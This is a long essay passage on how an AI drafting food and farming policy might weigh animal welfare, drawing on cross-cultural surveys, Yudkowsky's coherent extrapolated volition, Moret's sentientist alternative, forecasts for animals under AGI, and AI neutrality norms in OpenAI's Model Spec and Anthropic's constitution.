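The Moral Machine is a website that asks visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when it is about to crash. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed about 40 million of these decisions from 233 countries and territories in *The Moral Machine experiment*. Sparing humans over pets was one of the three strongest preferences worldwide, along with sparing more lives and sparing the young.

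Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters by their pattern of answers. People in the Southern cluster, made up of Latin America, France and some places with French influence, favoured humans over pets much less strongly than people elsewhere. Translation probably doesn't explain the clusters, because they also appeared among participants who used only the pictures. However, participants chose to take part and may not represent their countries.

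The survey by Sinclair and colleagues partly fits this pattern. Participants in Brazil and Chile rated the welfare of dogs as more important than that of humans, but so did participants in Australia, which is not in the Southern cluster. People who rate dogs' welfare as more important also wouldn't necessarily save a dog before a human. They may give the higher rating because dogs can't look after themselves.

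Neither result shows much about attitudes toward farming. The only animals in the Moral Machine were cats and dogs, and someone who would save a person first in an emergency can still object to keeping hens in cages.

In *Children prioritize humans over animals less than adults do*, Wilks, Caviola and colleagues (2021) asked 622 adults and children aged five to nine to choose between saving different numbers of humans and different numbers of dogs or pigs. Children often saved several dogs over one human, and many valued a dog's life as much as a human's. They cared less about pigs, but most still saved ten pigs over one human. Almost all adults chose the human.

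This suggests that people learn to put humans far above animals as they grow up. Some will conclude that adults have acquired a prejudice, and others that children don't yet understand how much a person loses by dying. The fact that people learn this belief doesn't settle which view is right, since people also learn as they grow up that slavery is wrong.

Children may give less weight than adults to species itself, or to the difference in mental abilities between humans and animals. In *Becoming speciesist*, Caviola, Wilks and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these explanations by giving children and adults in the United States and Spain dilemmas about humans and monkeys with different mental abilities. If children overlook mental abilities, their answers are a poor model for adults who think those abilities matter.

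Wilks and colleagues also suspect that strong speciesism is less common in cultures with more vegetarians and more positive contact with animals, according to the Association for Psychological Science. Testing this would require similar experiments in places such as Gujarat, an Indian state with many Jains and vegetarian Hindus. Until researchers run them, an AI shouldn't assume that people everywhere grow up to be as speciesist as American adults.

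### One standard, local standards or the overlap

A company could give its AI one standard for the whole world. The best argument for this is that a hen in a cage suffers as much in Pakistan as in Denmark, but that is a moral claim about hens, which surveys of human attitudes can't establish. A standard based on the worldwide majority view would suit few places. Most people worldwide see nothing wrong with eating beef, so the AI would recommend cattle slaughter even to Indian states whose voters overwhelmingly reject it.

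Local standards would respect such differences, but national borders don't separate people by their norms. An Indian plan that banned beef would impose a Hindu norm on Muslims and Christians, and on Hindus who eat beef. Trade also complicates local standards, because if a Brazilian farm raises chickens for German shops, the AI has to know which country's standards to apply. In the Eurobarometer, 62% of Europeans wanted EU welfare rules to apply to imported food.

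The third option is to follow only the norms that people in all traditions share. This seems modest, since nobody would have to accept a foreign norm. But these examples show that the traditions disagree about many practices, and shared norms would not settle those disagreements.

| Practice | Who objects | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Killing a well-kept chicken quickly for food | Jains, and many Hindus and Buddhists | Most Jewish, Muslim and Christian authorities |
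| Slaughtering a cow | Most Hindus | Most meat eaters in other traditions |
| Cutting an animal's throat without stunning it | The Danish government, which bans it | Orthodox rabbis and many Muslim scholars |
| Killing male chicks on their first day | 75% of Europeans | 45% of Slovaks |
| Catching a fish for sport and releasing it | Kluane hunters | Many anglers |

The "overlap" between traditions could mean the things they all condemn or the things they all accept. If the AI opposes only what everyone condemns, it will oppose nothing in the table and permit almost any farm. If it recommends only what everyone accepts, it will rule out everything in the table and almost every farm, and a strict Jain's objections would also rule out potatoes. Including more traditions makes both versions more extreme, because a new group can only shorten either list.

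A less demanding version would count a norm as shared if, say, at least 80% of people in every country hold it. In the Eurobarometer, four norms about farming pass this test in every EU country. Farmers should give animals enough space to move, lie down and stand up, feed them properly in suitable surroundings, use trained staff, and not keep them in individual cages. A rule against cutting off tails, beaks and other body parts fails because only 76% of Latvians called it important, but it would pass with a threshold of 75%. People may also call a norm important without being willing to pay much for it. Only 60% of Europeans said they would pay anything extra for products from welfare-friendly farms, and only 14% would pay more than 10% extra.

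### Whether everyone condemns needless cruelty

People who see a moral overlap between traditions may say that it needn't consist of rules about particular practices, because nearly everyone condemns needless cruelty to animals. This is true of the clearest cases, since it is hard to find a tradition that approves of burning a cat just for fun.

People agree less about whether hurting an animal is wrong when the person doing it gains something that others value. Bullfighting is legal in Spain and cockfighting in the Philippines, and their defenders speak of art, skill or heritage. They think the suffering serves a purpose, so they don't see themselves as favouring needless cruelty.

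The word "needless", like Engel's phrase "for no good reason", leaves people to decide for themselves what counts as a need. For a Jain, the taste of meat is never a good enough reason to kill. The Catholic catechism counts food as a legitimate reason, and Isserles counted medicine as one. All of them could condemn needless cruelty and still disagree about whether it is wrong to keep an animal in a particular cage.

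The phrase still means that anyone who makes animals suffer owes a reason, which someone who thought animals didn't matter at all would deny. An AI could apply this in every country by asking ministers what each painful practice achieves and whether a gentler method would achieve it too. Asking for a reason can count against a practice even for people who accept eating meat. In his ruling on veal, Feinstein didn't object to eating calves, but he didn't think whiter meat was a good enough reason for how they lived.

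Cultures and religions seem to agree more firmly on duties of basic care than on the ban on cruelty. Jewish law gives working animals a day of rest, the Islamic story of the cat condemns starving an animal, and Jain communities run shelters for old and injured ones. The survey answers about food and space are consistent with this. The AI could make such duties a minimum in every food plan and let each country add its own rules about slaughter and species.

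Even this minimum depends on how people understand care. A farmer in Bangladesh may think that a hen is doing well if she is healthy and lays eggs, and some caged hens are healthy and lay eggs. In Sinclair's survey, about 74% of participants agreed that chickens need room to explore, but agreement was lowest in India, despite its many vegetarians. Researchers could test whether the shared minimum rules out cages by running, in several countries, the study of informed approval proposed earlier, and also asking participants whether a farmer who cages hens is treating them decently.

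## Extrapolated volition: what humanity would want under ideal conditions

An AI that follows informed preferences corrects for people's factual mistakes, and one that follows reflective views also predicts how moral arguments would change their minds. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would go further and predict what everyone alive would want if they had learned, thought and matured far more than any real person can, then act where their wishes agreed.

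In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (CEV), Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that the initial goal of a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should be what humanity would want under ideal conditions. He didn't want programmers to permanently build their own moral opinions into such a system, because people sometimes discover that a practice they considered normal is terrible, as they did with slavery. He listed keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school among the present-day practices that might turn out to be terrible. Factory farming is an obvious candidate. Whether CEV would end it depends on how the AI combines people's wishes and whether animals' wishes count.

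### From one person's wish to humanity's

Suppose Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition, since Fred would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was. Similarly, if a shopper chooses a box of eggs because she wrongly thinks the hens live outdoors, her volition is for eggs from hens that do.

CEV starts with what people would want if they *knew more*, which corrects mistakes like Fred's. It also includes what they would want if they *thought faster*, which covers thinking for longer and more intelligently. Someone who believes that only cages can make eggs affordable might find a better way if she could work on the problem for years.

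The AI must also consider what people would want if they *were more the people they wished they were*. Yudkowsky imagines that Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own, so the AI would disregard his wish to kill. But this clause doesn't always help animals. The farmer's son described earlier pities the pigs on slaughter day and wishes he didn't, so extrapolating his volition could remove the pity.

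Finally, people would have *grown up farther together*. The AI has to model how people influence one another, because someone who did all their thinking alone would be a poor guide to what humanity wants.

The remaining clauses limit what the AI does with these predictions. It acts only where people's extrapolated wishes converge and support one another. If the future depends on choices people haven't made yet, the AI leaves the options open. It ignores desires that people wouldn't want it to count, and it can rewrite or replace the procedure if extrapolated humanity prefers something else.

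Yudkowsky uses three terms for what can make an extrapolation a poor basis for action.

| Term | Meaning | Example from farming |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The AI can't predict one outcome with confidence | A citizen might decide that pigs matter as much as dogs, or might not, depending on whom she meets |
| Muddle | The person's wishes contradict each other | A shopper objects to cages, but would also be angry if a cage ban made eggs dearer |
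| Distance | The extrapolated wish is hard to explain to the person as they are now | A farmer would need years of argument before he agreed that his sheds were wrong |

A person would readily agree with a wish at a short distance once someone explained it to them, but would find a wish at a long distance incomprehensible. All three problems should make the AI more reluctant to pursue a goal than to heed a warning. For example, if people's distant future selves would value cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can understand, the AI shouldn't fill the world with cheesecake, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecake they have.

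Yudkowsky is much stricter about one person helping another. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer to him, because people are bad at extrapolating one another and too eager to interfere for others' own good. The AI drafting the food plan is closer to a human adviser than to a superintelligence. It can't reliably predict how a nation would mature, and ministers could use its predictions to overrule the citizens they claim to serve. So the paper that proposed CEV gives little support for basing next year's farming rules on it.

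### Cheap meat against a strong objection

CEV considers how strong and clear a preference is, not only how many people hold it. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%. Strength can come from emotion or from a settled philosophy.

He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how the rule could work for factory farming. Suppose the weight of a wish is the percentage of people who hold it, times its strength from 0 to 10, times its clarity, which is 1 for an unmuddled wish and lower for a muddled one. Suppose also that 60% of people want cheap meat from factory farms, but many of them dislike how the animals live, so the clarity of their wish is 0.5. Another 10% object to factory farming with a strength of 9 and a clarity of 1. The rest don't mind either way.

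| Situation | Wish for factory-farmed meat | Objection to it | Heavier side |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap substitute | 60 × 5 × 0.5 = 150 | 10 × 9 × 1 = 90 | Wish for meat |
| Cheap substitute that tastes the same | 60 × 1 × 0.5 = 30 | 10 × 9 × 1 = 90 | Objection |

The majority's moral views are the same in both cases, but they have less to lose when there is a substitute. In this example, the objection outweighs the wish for meat whenever the strength of that wish is below 3.

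Reflection could also strengthen the case for meat by removing the muddle. If the 60% thought carefully and concluded that animals matter very little, the clarity of their wish would rise from 0.5 to 1. Their wish would then need a strength of only 1.5 to match the objection.

Even a stronger objection to factory farming might not be enough to end it. Yudkowsky wants agreement to be easier to block than to create, and he requires more agreement for steering humanity towards a particular future than for preventing something. A ban on factory farming prevents one practice and leaves people free to farm and eat in other ways, so it should need less agreement than a rule that everyone must follow a particular diet. But if the ban made meat too expensive for most people, it would also decide much of what they ate.

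If the two sides cancel each other out, the AI does nothing and the farms stay open. Inaction favours whoever benefits from the way things are, although it looks neutral.

Yudkowsky weakened these rules before he published the paper because he had begun to worry that a process which always required compromise would make it hard to adopt better rules for the process itself. He came to see weighing strength against numbers as something extrapolated humanity might choose, rather than a fixed part of the initial design. The calculation above shows how his rule would work if it were kept.

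### Why animals have no vote

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a page on Arbital, a website about AI alignment. He presents CEV as a goal for people who are extremely confident that they can align a superintelligence, and advises against trying it with the first one.

On this page he claims that vegans and animal-rights activists don't need to seize control of CEV to make it protect animals. He expects that once a superintelligence exists, most people won't gain much from hurting animals, so a small group that strongly opposes hurting them should be able to prevent it.

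The case of the cheap substitute is plausible in a world where an AI can make perfect imitation steak, but a thirty-year food plan has to cover the years before that. Some people also value the practice itself. An imitation is no use to a family that sacrifices a sheep every year as a religious duty, and their wish to continue may be as strong and clear as any vegan's wish.

The claim also relies on combining wishes in a way that protects minorities. Arbital suggests the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model", in which delegates for different views bargain and can use most of their influence on what matters most to them. A 2023 note accepts Thomas Cederborg's objection to a version of this model in which a randomly chosen delegate becomes dictator if the bargaining fails.

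Suppose 99% of delegates would create a world worth +1 to everyone, and 1% would create one worth −100 to everyone else. The expected result for a delegate in the majority is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

An empty future, worth 0, would be slightly better than that, so the majority would be better off giving up everything in return for a promise of no harm. A rule that lets a few vegans protect animals might therefore also let a few cruel people take control of the future. Whether CEV protects animals depends partly on details of the bargaining that have nothing to do with how much people care about animals.

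The extrapolation base, the set of beings whose wishes the AI extrapolates and combines, contains only people alive now. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals. First, people who think mammals matter could be wrong, and if they are right, extrapolated humans will discover this and protect mammals anyway. Second, extrapolated animals might have very strange wishes, such as to rule other suffering animals as god-emperors. Third, many people don't care about animals, so those who do should use some of their own influence to protect them.

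According to the page, the argument from error and the argument from strange wishes would equally justify extrapolating the volition of only the people who build the AI. The case for including the rest of humanity therefore rests on the remaining reason, which treats CEV as an agreement to prevent a fight over who controls the future. Other mammals don't fund the project, can't block it and won't resent being left out, so they aren't party to the agreement.

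Yudkowsky's proposed extrapolation includes babies and isolated tribes who have never heard of AI. He argues that ignoring powerless living people would be unkind, that they will live in the future the AI creates, and that their relatives might object. Animals will live in that future too, and some people would object on their behalf. If kindness is a reason to include the powerless, he needs a further reason to exclude animals.

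The computer scientist Stuart Russell takes a related view in *Human Compatible* (2019). He thinks human preferences already include concern for animals' well-being, and that an AI that planned further ahead than people do might serve this concern better than they do. He also thinks it would be hard to justify building an AI that cares more about animals than humans do. The votes on hen cages support his first claim, because people used the law to protect animals when they had the chance. But under Russell's approach, a species that nobody cares about gets no protection.

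### Moret's case for including every sentient being

Moret argues in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) does too little to protect animals. He compares it with two hypothetical alternatives, one that extrapolates only the wishes of the chief executive whose laboratory builds the AI, and another that extrapolates only the wishes of men.

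Suppose an AI extrapolated only a chief executive's volition. After enough reflection, he might care about everyone else as much as himself. But he might not, and then everyone else could suffer. Nobody would accept that risk if the AI could consult all humans instead. Moret thinks excluding animals from the extrapolation is unjustified for the same reason, because their interests would count only as far as humans happened to care about them.

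Moret thinks animals are in more danger than the excluded people in these examples. Humans tend to care most about those close and similar to them, so a reflective executive would probably care more about other people than reflective humans would care about hens. He treats factory farming as evidence of this. If men had confined and slaughtered women on the same scale, people would have much more reason to fear an AI that consulted only men.

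Factory farming is weaker evidence than this comparison suggests, since CEV is meant to discount behaviour that people would reject after reflection. But many of the Californian students were still unpersuaded after their class on meat ethics, so Moret has good reason not to assume that CEV would protect animals.

Yudkowsky worries about beings whose volition isn't extrapolated. The Arbital page considers the possibility that 90% of extrapolated humanity would allow people to own artificial minds as slaves. As a safeguard, it suggests letting the people who contributed to the project approve or reject the result. If they reject it, the AI runs the extrapolation again without the parts of people that would ignore others' welfare if they had unchecked power. It isn't clear whether "others" includes animals. If it does, the safeguard might exclude much of what most meat eaters want.

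### The argument from astronomical suffering

Moret's strongest reason for changing CEV is the amount of suffering a superintelligence could cause or allow. He focuses on "s-risks", events that would cause vastly more suffering than has ever existed on Earth.

Humans with such an AI might settle other planets and take wild animals with them, perhaps because they enjoy nature. Many of those animals would starve or be eaten. The AI's own operations might also rely on programs that can suffer, and it might simulate whole ecosystems for research. Some people might create suffering minds for entertainment.

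Moret thinks animals and digital minds are more likely to suffer on this scale than excluded humans would be. Copying a digital mind may take few resources. Wild animals keep reproducing without anyone's help, whereas humans would try to escape or change their conditions. People may also harm an unfamiliar mind without knowing, because it is harder to tell whether it is suffering. He argues that the possible harm is so large that even a small chance of it is a very strong reason to prefer a different goal.

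The conclusion depends on whether a large enough harm can make up for a small and unknown probability. Like Huemer's calculation about factory farming, it will be more persuasive to people who multiply harms by probabilities. It also assumes that an AI could correctly extrapolate humanity's volition and still produce a future full of suffering. The comparison with the chief executive doesn't depend on any of this speculation and applies just as well to hens on Earth.

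### How his proposal would work

Under Moret's alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, the AI would do what all sentient beings would agree they wanted under ideal conditions. It would include any being with a non-negligible chance of being sentient, since waiting for certainty would risk harming beings that turn out to matter. It would extrapolate from models of their minds, so the animals themselves would not have to become more intelligent.

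If the AI tried to satisfy everyone who would exist after its action, it could cheat by creating huge numbers of digital minds with wishes that are easy to grant. To prevent this, Moret proposes that the AI act at each moment on the wishes of the beings that exist then. New beings join the extrapolation base once they exist, but those already in it decide whether to create them.

Moret expects this to make astronomical suffering almost impossible, because the victims would count as soon as they existed and would strongly oppose their own suffering. However, some would have to begin suffering, or at least exist, before they had any say. A group within the base might also want to create many minds that shared its opinions to gain votes. Moret thinks extrapolated beings would know better than to create minds that would take control for worthless ends, but a group that approved of those ends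 might create them deliberately.

Many wild animals hunt, so including them could give an AI violent goals. Moret replies that the prey's wish to avoid suffering would outweigh the predators' wishes. Some say most people would vote against his proposal. He answers that everyone affected by a decision has a claim to representation, and that the vote wrongly excludes animals.

He claims only that there are strong reasons for his proposal. Its dangers might outweigh them, so he doesn't conclude that anyone should build such an AI. An error could be worse if the AI's goal covers more minds. The AI might create many digital minds but fail to detect their suffering, or a mistake in its code might make it pursue the opposite of what all sentient beings want. Trying to include animals might also provoke a backlash that left them worse off.

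### Whose standard, and whose wishes?

A critic could say that Moret's argument assumes what it needs to prove. Astronomical suffering among animals is a reason to change CEV only if animals matter, so the argument won't persuade someone who thinks they don't. Moret relies on other philosophers' arguments that any being capable of good and bad experiences has moral claims. His paper is therefore mainly for people who already think animals matter but would still leave them out of the extrapolation base.

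However, leaving animals out also requires a moral judgment. Yudkowsky concedes that "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision". He argues that extrapolating only from living humans is a good way to avoid conflict, because people with opposed moral views could all accept it. That is a reason to adopt the rule, but it doesn't show that the rule is fair to animals.

It is also unclear what it would mean to extrapolate a hen's volition. Moret argues that humans can't work out their own extrapolated volitions either, so if an AI can model the necessary improvements in a human mind, it can probably do the same for a simpler one. But humans give the AI some guidance about which changes count as improvements. Fred, for example, hopes to become less hateful. A hen presumably has no view about what kind of hen she would like to be, so the AI would have to decide for her which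 changes count as improvements.

Yudkowsky sees a similar problem with babies. Nothing in a six-month-old's mind requires it to become an ordinary adult, so extrapolating a baby strictly from its own wishes might produce a strange "super-infant". Parents can at least say how children normally develop, but there is no comparable guide for hens, because no hen has ever grown into a creature that understands moral arguments.

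A simpler approach would be to count what hens want now, such as food, space and freedom from pain. This resembles Ziesche's suggestion that AI systems infer animals' preferences from their behaviour. These wants would be enough to give a reason against most cages, but someone would have to decide how much weight they get.

### The problem of numbers

The weight given to each animal matters a great deal once very small animals are included. There are roughly 20 quadrillion ants, so if each counted as much as a human, ants together would count about 2.5 million times as much as humanity. An AI that tried to satisfy as many wishes as possible would then act almost entirely for ants.

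Giving more weight to larger brains doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a human brain has about 10¹⁴ connections between nerve cells and an ant's has about 10⁸, and the AI weights each animal by the logarithm of its number of connections. Each human then gets a weight of 14 and each ant a weight of 8, so ants collectively still outweigh humans by about 1.4 million to one. Weighting animals by the food and space they need would avoid the problem, but few people think a being's moral importance depends on those needs.

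Predators pose another problem, since they need to eat and their prey don't want to be eaten. An AI that tried to respect both interests might have to feed every predator artificial meat and use birth control to keep prey from overpopulating. Parasites are an even harder case because many can survive only by harming another animal.

Critics who find these problems unmanageable conclude that animals should have no independent moral value in the goals of the first superintelligence, because a mistake could be fatal to humans. They think animals should matter only to the extent that humans care about them, at least until technology makes something better practical. This approach would favour animals that people care about more, such as kittens, over animals such as carp.

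These are serious objections to giving every animal an equal share in deciding the future, but protecting animals from cruelty doesn't require that. A country can ban beating dogs without giving dogs a say in government. The food plan could give weight to the interests of pigs and hens without managing wild ecosystems or counting ants. The argument from numbers is therefore much stronger against Moret's proposal than against rules for farms.

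### Whether extrapolation would converge

CEV assumes that people would agree about some things if they knew and thought more. One reason Yudkowsky gives to expect this is that some disagreements come from factual errors, poor reasoning, or impulses people wish they didn't have. He also thinks kind wishes reinforce one another, while hatreds cancel out. For example, two enemies each want the other to lose, but someone who wishes them both well wants something each can accept.

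On factory farming, correcting factual errors should produce some agreement, because many people wrongly believe that farmers treat most animals well. The argument that kind wishes reinforce one another while hatreds cancel out is less helpful, because most meat eaters don't hate chickens. They want cheap food, and those wishes also reinforce one another.

The result may also depend on how the AI carries out the extrapolation. The citizen who objects to keeping a dog in a crate but not a sow may come to object to both if the AI first shows her how sows live. The same facts may move her less if the AI first makes her more like the tough, unsentimental person she wishes she were. Modelling people together adds more uncertainty, because if they follow one another, as the Californian students seem to have done with their pledges, humanity's conclusions might depend on who spoke first.

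Yudkowsky accepts that different starting procedures might lead to several stable results, each best by its own standard, and he would be content with any that people found good to live in. If the extrapolated wishes don't agree, he thinks the AI should try a small number of reasonable alternatives and then stop. According to Arbital, the AI should act where people agree, such as on not wanting to die, and leave matters such as pizza toppings alone.

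For someone who thinks animals matter, some results of extrapolation could be much better than others. One might have no animal farms, while another might have contented humans and billions of confined hens. It also matters whether the AI treats a disagreement about pepperoni as a matter of taste in pizza toppings or of how pigs should be treated.

No experiment can show what humanity would want after centuries of hypothetical growth. The study of informed approval proposed earlier could test a smaller step by checking whether groups that learned the facts in different orders reached the same view of sow stalls. Disagreement would be strong evidence that the procedure matters, but agreement would be only weak evidence about what CEV would produce, because the participants would have changed much less than humanity would over those centuries.

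### Forecasts for animals

In March 2026, members of the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a website for people trying to do as much good as they can, debated the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals" (*AGI & Animals Debate Week*, 2026). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.

One contributor to the forum that year compared three possible goals for a superintelligence. The first was something like CEV, locked in permanently so that later moral change couldn't revise the AI's values. The second was to be corrigible, meaning that the AI lets the people responsible for it correct it and change its goals. The third was to follow today's human values, also locked in.

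| Goal of the AI | Contributor's forecast for animals |
|---|---|
| Locked-in extrapolated values | More than 75% likely to be good |
| Corrigibility | More than 60% likely to be good |
| Locked-in current values | Probably not terrible, but far from the best possible future |

The argument was that humanity's extrapolated volition would include more concern for animals than people show now, because people already express some concern and thinking harder about ethics tends to increase it. A corrigible AI would give people time to develop that greater concern themselves, though they might never do so, whereas locking in current values would prevent it.

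The same contributor later became less confident that CEV was realistic. Most alignment research doesn't aim at anything like it. Developers train AI systems to follow instructions or lists of virtues, and nobody knows how a superintelligence trained this way would weigh a pig's suffering against a person's wish for bacon. The contributor now estimated an 80% chance that a deep solution such as CEV would be good for animals, and a 50% chance that today's popular methods would be.

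To combine them, the contributor assumed a 30% chance that people would have time for a deep solution, because AI progress slowed or they deliberately paused it, and a 15% chance that today's methods would work. The chance that an aligned superintelligence would be good for animals was then

(0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / (0.30 + 0.15) = 0.70

The result is sensitive to the guess about deep solutions. Changing that guess from 80% to 60% lowers the result to about 57%. The 50% for current methods reflects the contributor's ignorance of how those methods would turn out, not a record of successes and failures.

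Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist who works on strategy at the charity Wild Animal Initiative, estimated a chance of about 30% that AGI would go well for animals if it went well for humans. He focused on wild animals and thought AGI would most likely go well for humans by being aligned with something close to current human values. His estimate differs from the 70% partly because the two assume different kinds of alignment and concern different animals, and an AI could replace all factory-farmed meat without helping wild animals.

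In *AGI & Animals* (2026), the forum's discussion thread, a reader saw a slight majority against the statement in the final vote. Votes clustered around "mostly disagree" and "slightly agree", with few at "mostly agree". In *Best of*, a list of recommended posts, the organiser singled out Jim Buhler's case because it balances the arguments so evenly that the reader has no reason to lean either way. The voters were self-selected members of a community unusually interested in both AI and animals, so the vote shows only how divided that community is.

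Nobody has built an aligned superintelligence, so none of these percentages is based on observing one. The forecast of more than 75% has the most evidence behind it. It drew on the 2017 poll about banning factory farming and on surveys of ethicists, both of which are weaker guides to the public's reflective views than they first appear. The classroom experiments are better evidence, but they can't show whether concern would keep growing under CEV or whether an AI would extrapolate correctly.

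This uncertainty is a reason to prefer an AI that people can still correct. If developers lock in a mistaken extrapolation, the mistake may last as long as the AI does. But a corrigible AI would keep factory farms running as long as the people in charge wanted them, and farms slaughter more than 80 billion land animals each year.

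## Eating animals as reasonable disagreement or as moral error

Keeping an AI open to correction doesn't settle how it should behave until someone corrects it, and its users already disagree about eating animals. One response is a neutrality norm, which says an AI should not take sides on questions where people reasonably disagree. This norm covers factory farming only if people can reasonably defend the practice. If defending it is as serious a mistake as defending slavery, an AI that stays neutral is making excuses for a grave wrong.

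### What makes disagreement reasonable

In *Political Liberalism* (1993), John Rawls, who described reflective equilibrium, wrote that people in a free country will hold different religions and moral views even if they all reason carefully and in good faith. He called people reasonable if they are willing to live by fair terms that others could accept, and if they admit that moral questions are hard for everyone, including themselves. He listed six sources of disagreement among such people, which he called the "burdens of judgment", and all six apply to disagreement about farming animals.

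| Source of disagreement | Example from farming |
|---|---|
| The evidence is complex and conflicting | Scientists disagree about what fish feel |
| People weigh the same considerations differently | Two voters care about both hens and food prices, but rank them differently |
| Concepts are vague in hard cases | "Cruel" clearly covers burning a cat, but people dispute whether it covers a crowded barn |
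| Experience shapes judgment | A pig farmer's daughter and a city vegetarian have known different pigs |
| There are moral reasons on both sides | Cages harm hens, and cheap eggs help poor families |
| No society has room for every value | A ban on bullfighting ends a tradition that some people love |

If disagreement is reasonable in this sense, a government that imposes one group's religion on other citizens fails to treat them as equals. Rawls concluded that a state should justify its constitution and basic principles of justice with reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. A similar argument applies to AI companies, even though they aren't states, because an assistant that millions of people consult has a lot of influence.

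However, Rawls exempted people's relations with animals and the rest of nature from this restriction, so citizens may vote on such matters according to their own moral or religious convictions. A follower of Rawls can therefore accept California's cage ban. His theory gives an AI a reason not to answer the question on citizens' behalf, but it leaves citizens free to answer it themselves.

### The rules for ChatGPT and Claude

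OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 version) describes how the company wants its models to behave, including how they should handle moral questions. If a user asks whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should generally describe laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery, which the model should clearly call wrong. The company admits that its models may therefore stay neutral about things some people find immoral. Its reason is that "the goal of an AI assistant is to assist humanity, not to shape it".

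In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asks whether it is better to adopt a dog or get one from a breeder. The approved answer lists the advantages of each. The rejected one recommends adoption because shelters put many dogs down, and OpenAI calls its tone "overly moralistic".

OpenAI has revised the document several times since, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). The current version, announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, dates from 29 October 2026 and reorganises the company's guidance around five values. OpenAI still wants models to approach questions objectively. Users and developers can ask for a particular viewpoint, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne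 vos intentions* describes an example in which committed Democrats ask about a Supreme Court decision and should hear both sides' arguments. By the same logic, a vegan who asks about a new farming law should hear the farmers' arguments too.

The new version of OpenAI's Model Spec also bears on reflective views and extrapolated volition. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants, or what future society should choose". A model may mention consequences that a user has overlooked, but it must not treat its prediction of what she would decide as a decision she has already made. An AI that followed this rule could tell citizens what it expects them to think after reflection, but couldn't base a food plan on that forecast without asking them. OpenAI says its models do not yet fully reflect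 the new version, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

Anthropic has written a "constitution" for its model Claude (Fortune, 2026). According to an essay in Lawfare, the constitution prescribes professional reticence on contested political and social questions. The essay describes its values as those of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies, which treat the independent, rational individual as the basic unit of moral concern, a description that fits animals such as hens badly. But Anthropic also discusses whether AI systems could be conscious and have moral rights, so it doesn't assume that only humans can matter. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Mowshowitz, quotes Anthropic's warning that parts of its thinking may look "misguided and perhaps even deeply wrong in retrospect".

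OpenAI's exception in the 2025 version mentions only human rights, so factory farming would normally fall under the neutral default. But OpenAI also tells models to answer plainly where there is "no moral ambiguity or valid opposing perspective", and gives the example of whether tall people should be allowed to play sports. Someone has to decide whether the defence of factory farming counts as a valid perspective.

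### The case for staying neutral

Informed people disagree about eating animals. In the 2009 survey, 40% of American ethicists did not rate regularly eating mammals as bad. No measurement could end their disagreement, unlike a dispute about the shape of the Earth.

Eating meat is also legal almost everywhere and central to many ways of life. Meat is part of a relationship with God for a Muslim family that sacrifices a sheep at Eid al-Adha, and part of a relationship with the animal for a Kluane hunter who believes the moose has given itself to him. An assistant that told either of them they were doing wrong would also be criticising their religion or culture.

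The scale at which people use AI strengthens the case for neutrality. People now learn what to think about meat from parents, priests, farmers, novelists and campaigners, who make different mistakes. A single system that advised hundreds of millions of people would push them all in the same direction, and if it were wrong, fewer dissenters would remain to notice. The danger is the same whether the AI favours meat or opposes it, and a rule that allowed one company's chatbot to promote veganism would also allow another's to promote cheap meat. Even someone who is certain that factory farming is wrong therefore has a reason to want neutrality.

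None of this shows that every defence of factory farming is reasonable. The ethicists answered a question about eating mammals, not about how farmers keep them. Legality and tradition show that a society tolerates a practice, which is weak evidence that the practice is right.

### The case for moral error

Neutrality makes most sense when the people who disagree are also the ones who bear the consequences. Two neighbours can worship different gods without either losing anything. But if they disagree about whether one of them may beat his son, a policeman who stays neutral has in effect sided with the father. Critics of factory farming think pigs are in the son's position, because the practice harms them and they have no part in the argument.

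This seems to assume that pigs matter morally, which is part of what people dispute. The same difficulty arises with abortion. Opponents say it kills a third party, their critics deny that an early fetus is one, and many people consider this a clear case of reasonable disagreement. But most meat eaters already accept that a pig's suffering matters. In the European poll described earlier, 91% called it important to protect farm animals' welfare. The argument from harm to third parties therefore has firmer support against cruel farming than against abortion. It has less support against painless killing, because fewer people think death wrongs an animal.

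Slavery is the usual example of an error that a neutral observer would have missed. In 1800 it was legal in much of the world, whole regions depended on it, and educated people defended it. Under OpenAI's 2025 rule, models should give each view attention in proportion to its acceptance and to the evidence for it. An assistant in South Carolina in 1800 that considered only acceptance would have given most of the space to the slaveholders' view. Today's models can call slavery wrong partly because abolitionists took a side while people still disagreed about it.

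The comparison with slavery doesn't show that meat eaters are wrong. Majorities have also defended many harmless practices, such as shaking hands. And enslaved people could describe what was done to them and demand their freedom, which gave their contemporaries evidence of their wishes that pigs can't provide.

In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), Evan Williams argues that his readers' own society is probably committing some serious, large-scale wrong without realising it. His first argument is inductive: almost every past society did so, usually with a clear conscience, and it would be a surprising coincidence if the present one were an exception. His second is that a society can go wrong in many independent ways. It can be mistaken about who matters, what harms them, what it owes to foreigners or future people, or what the facts are.

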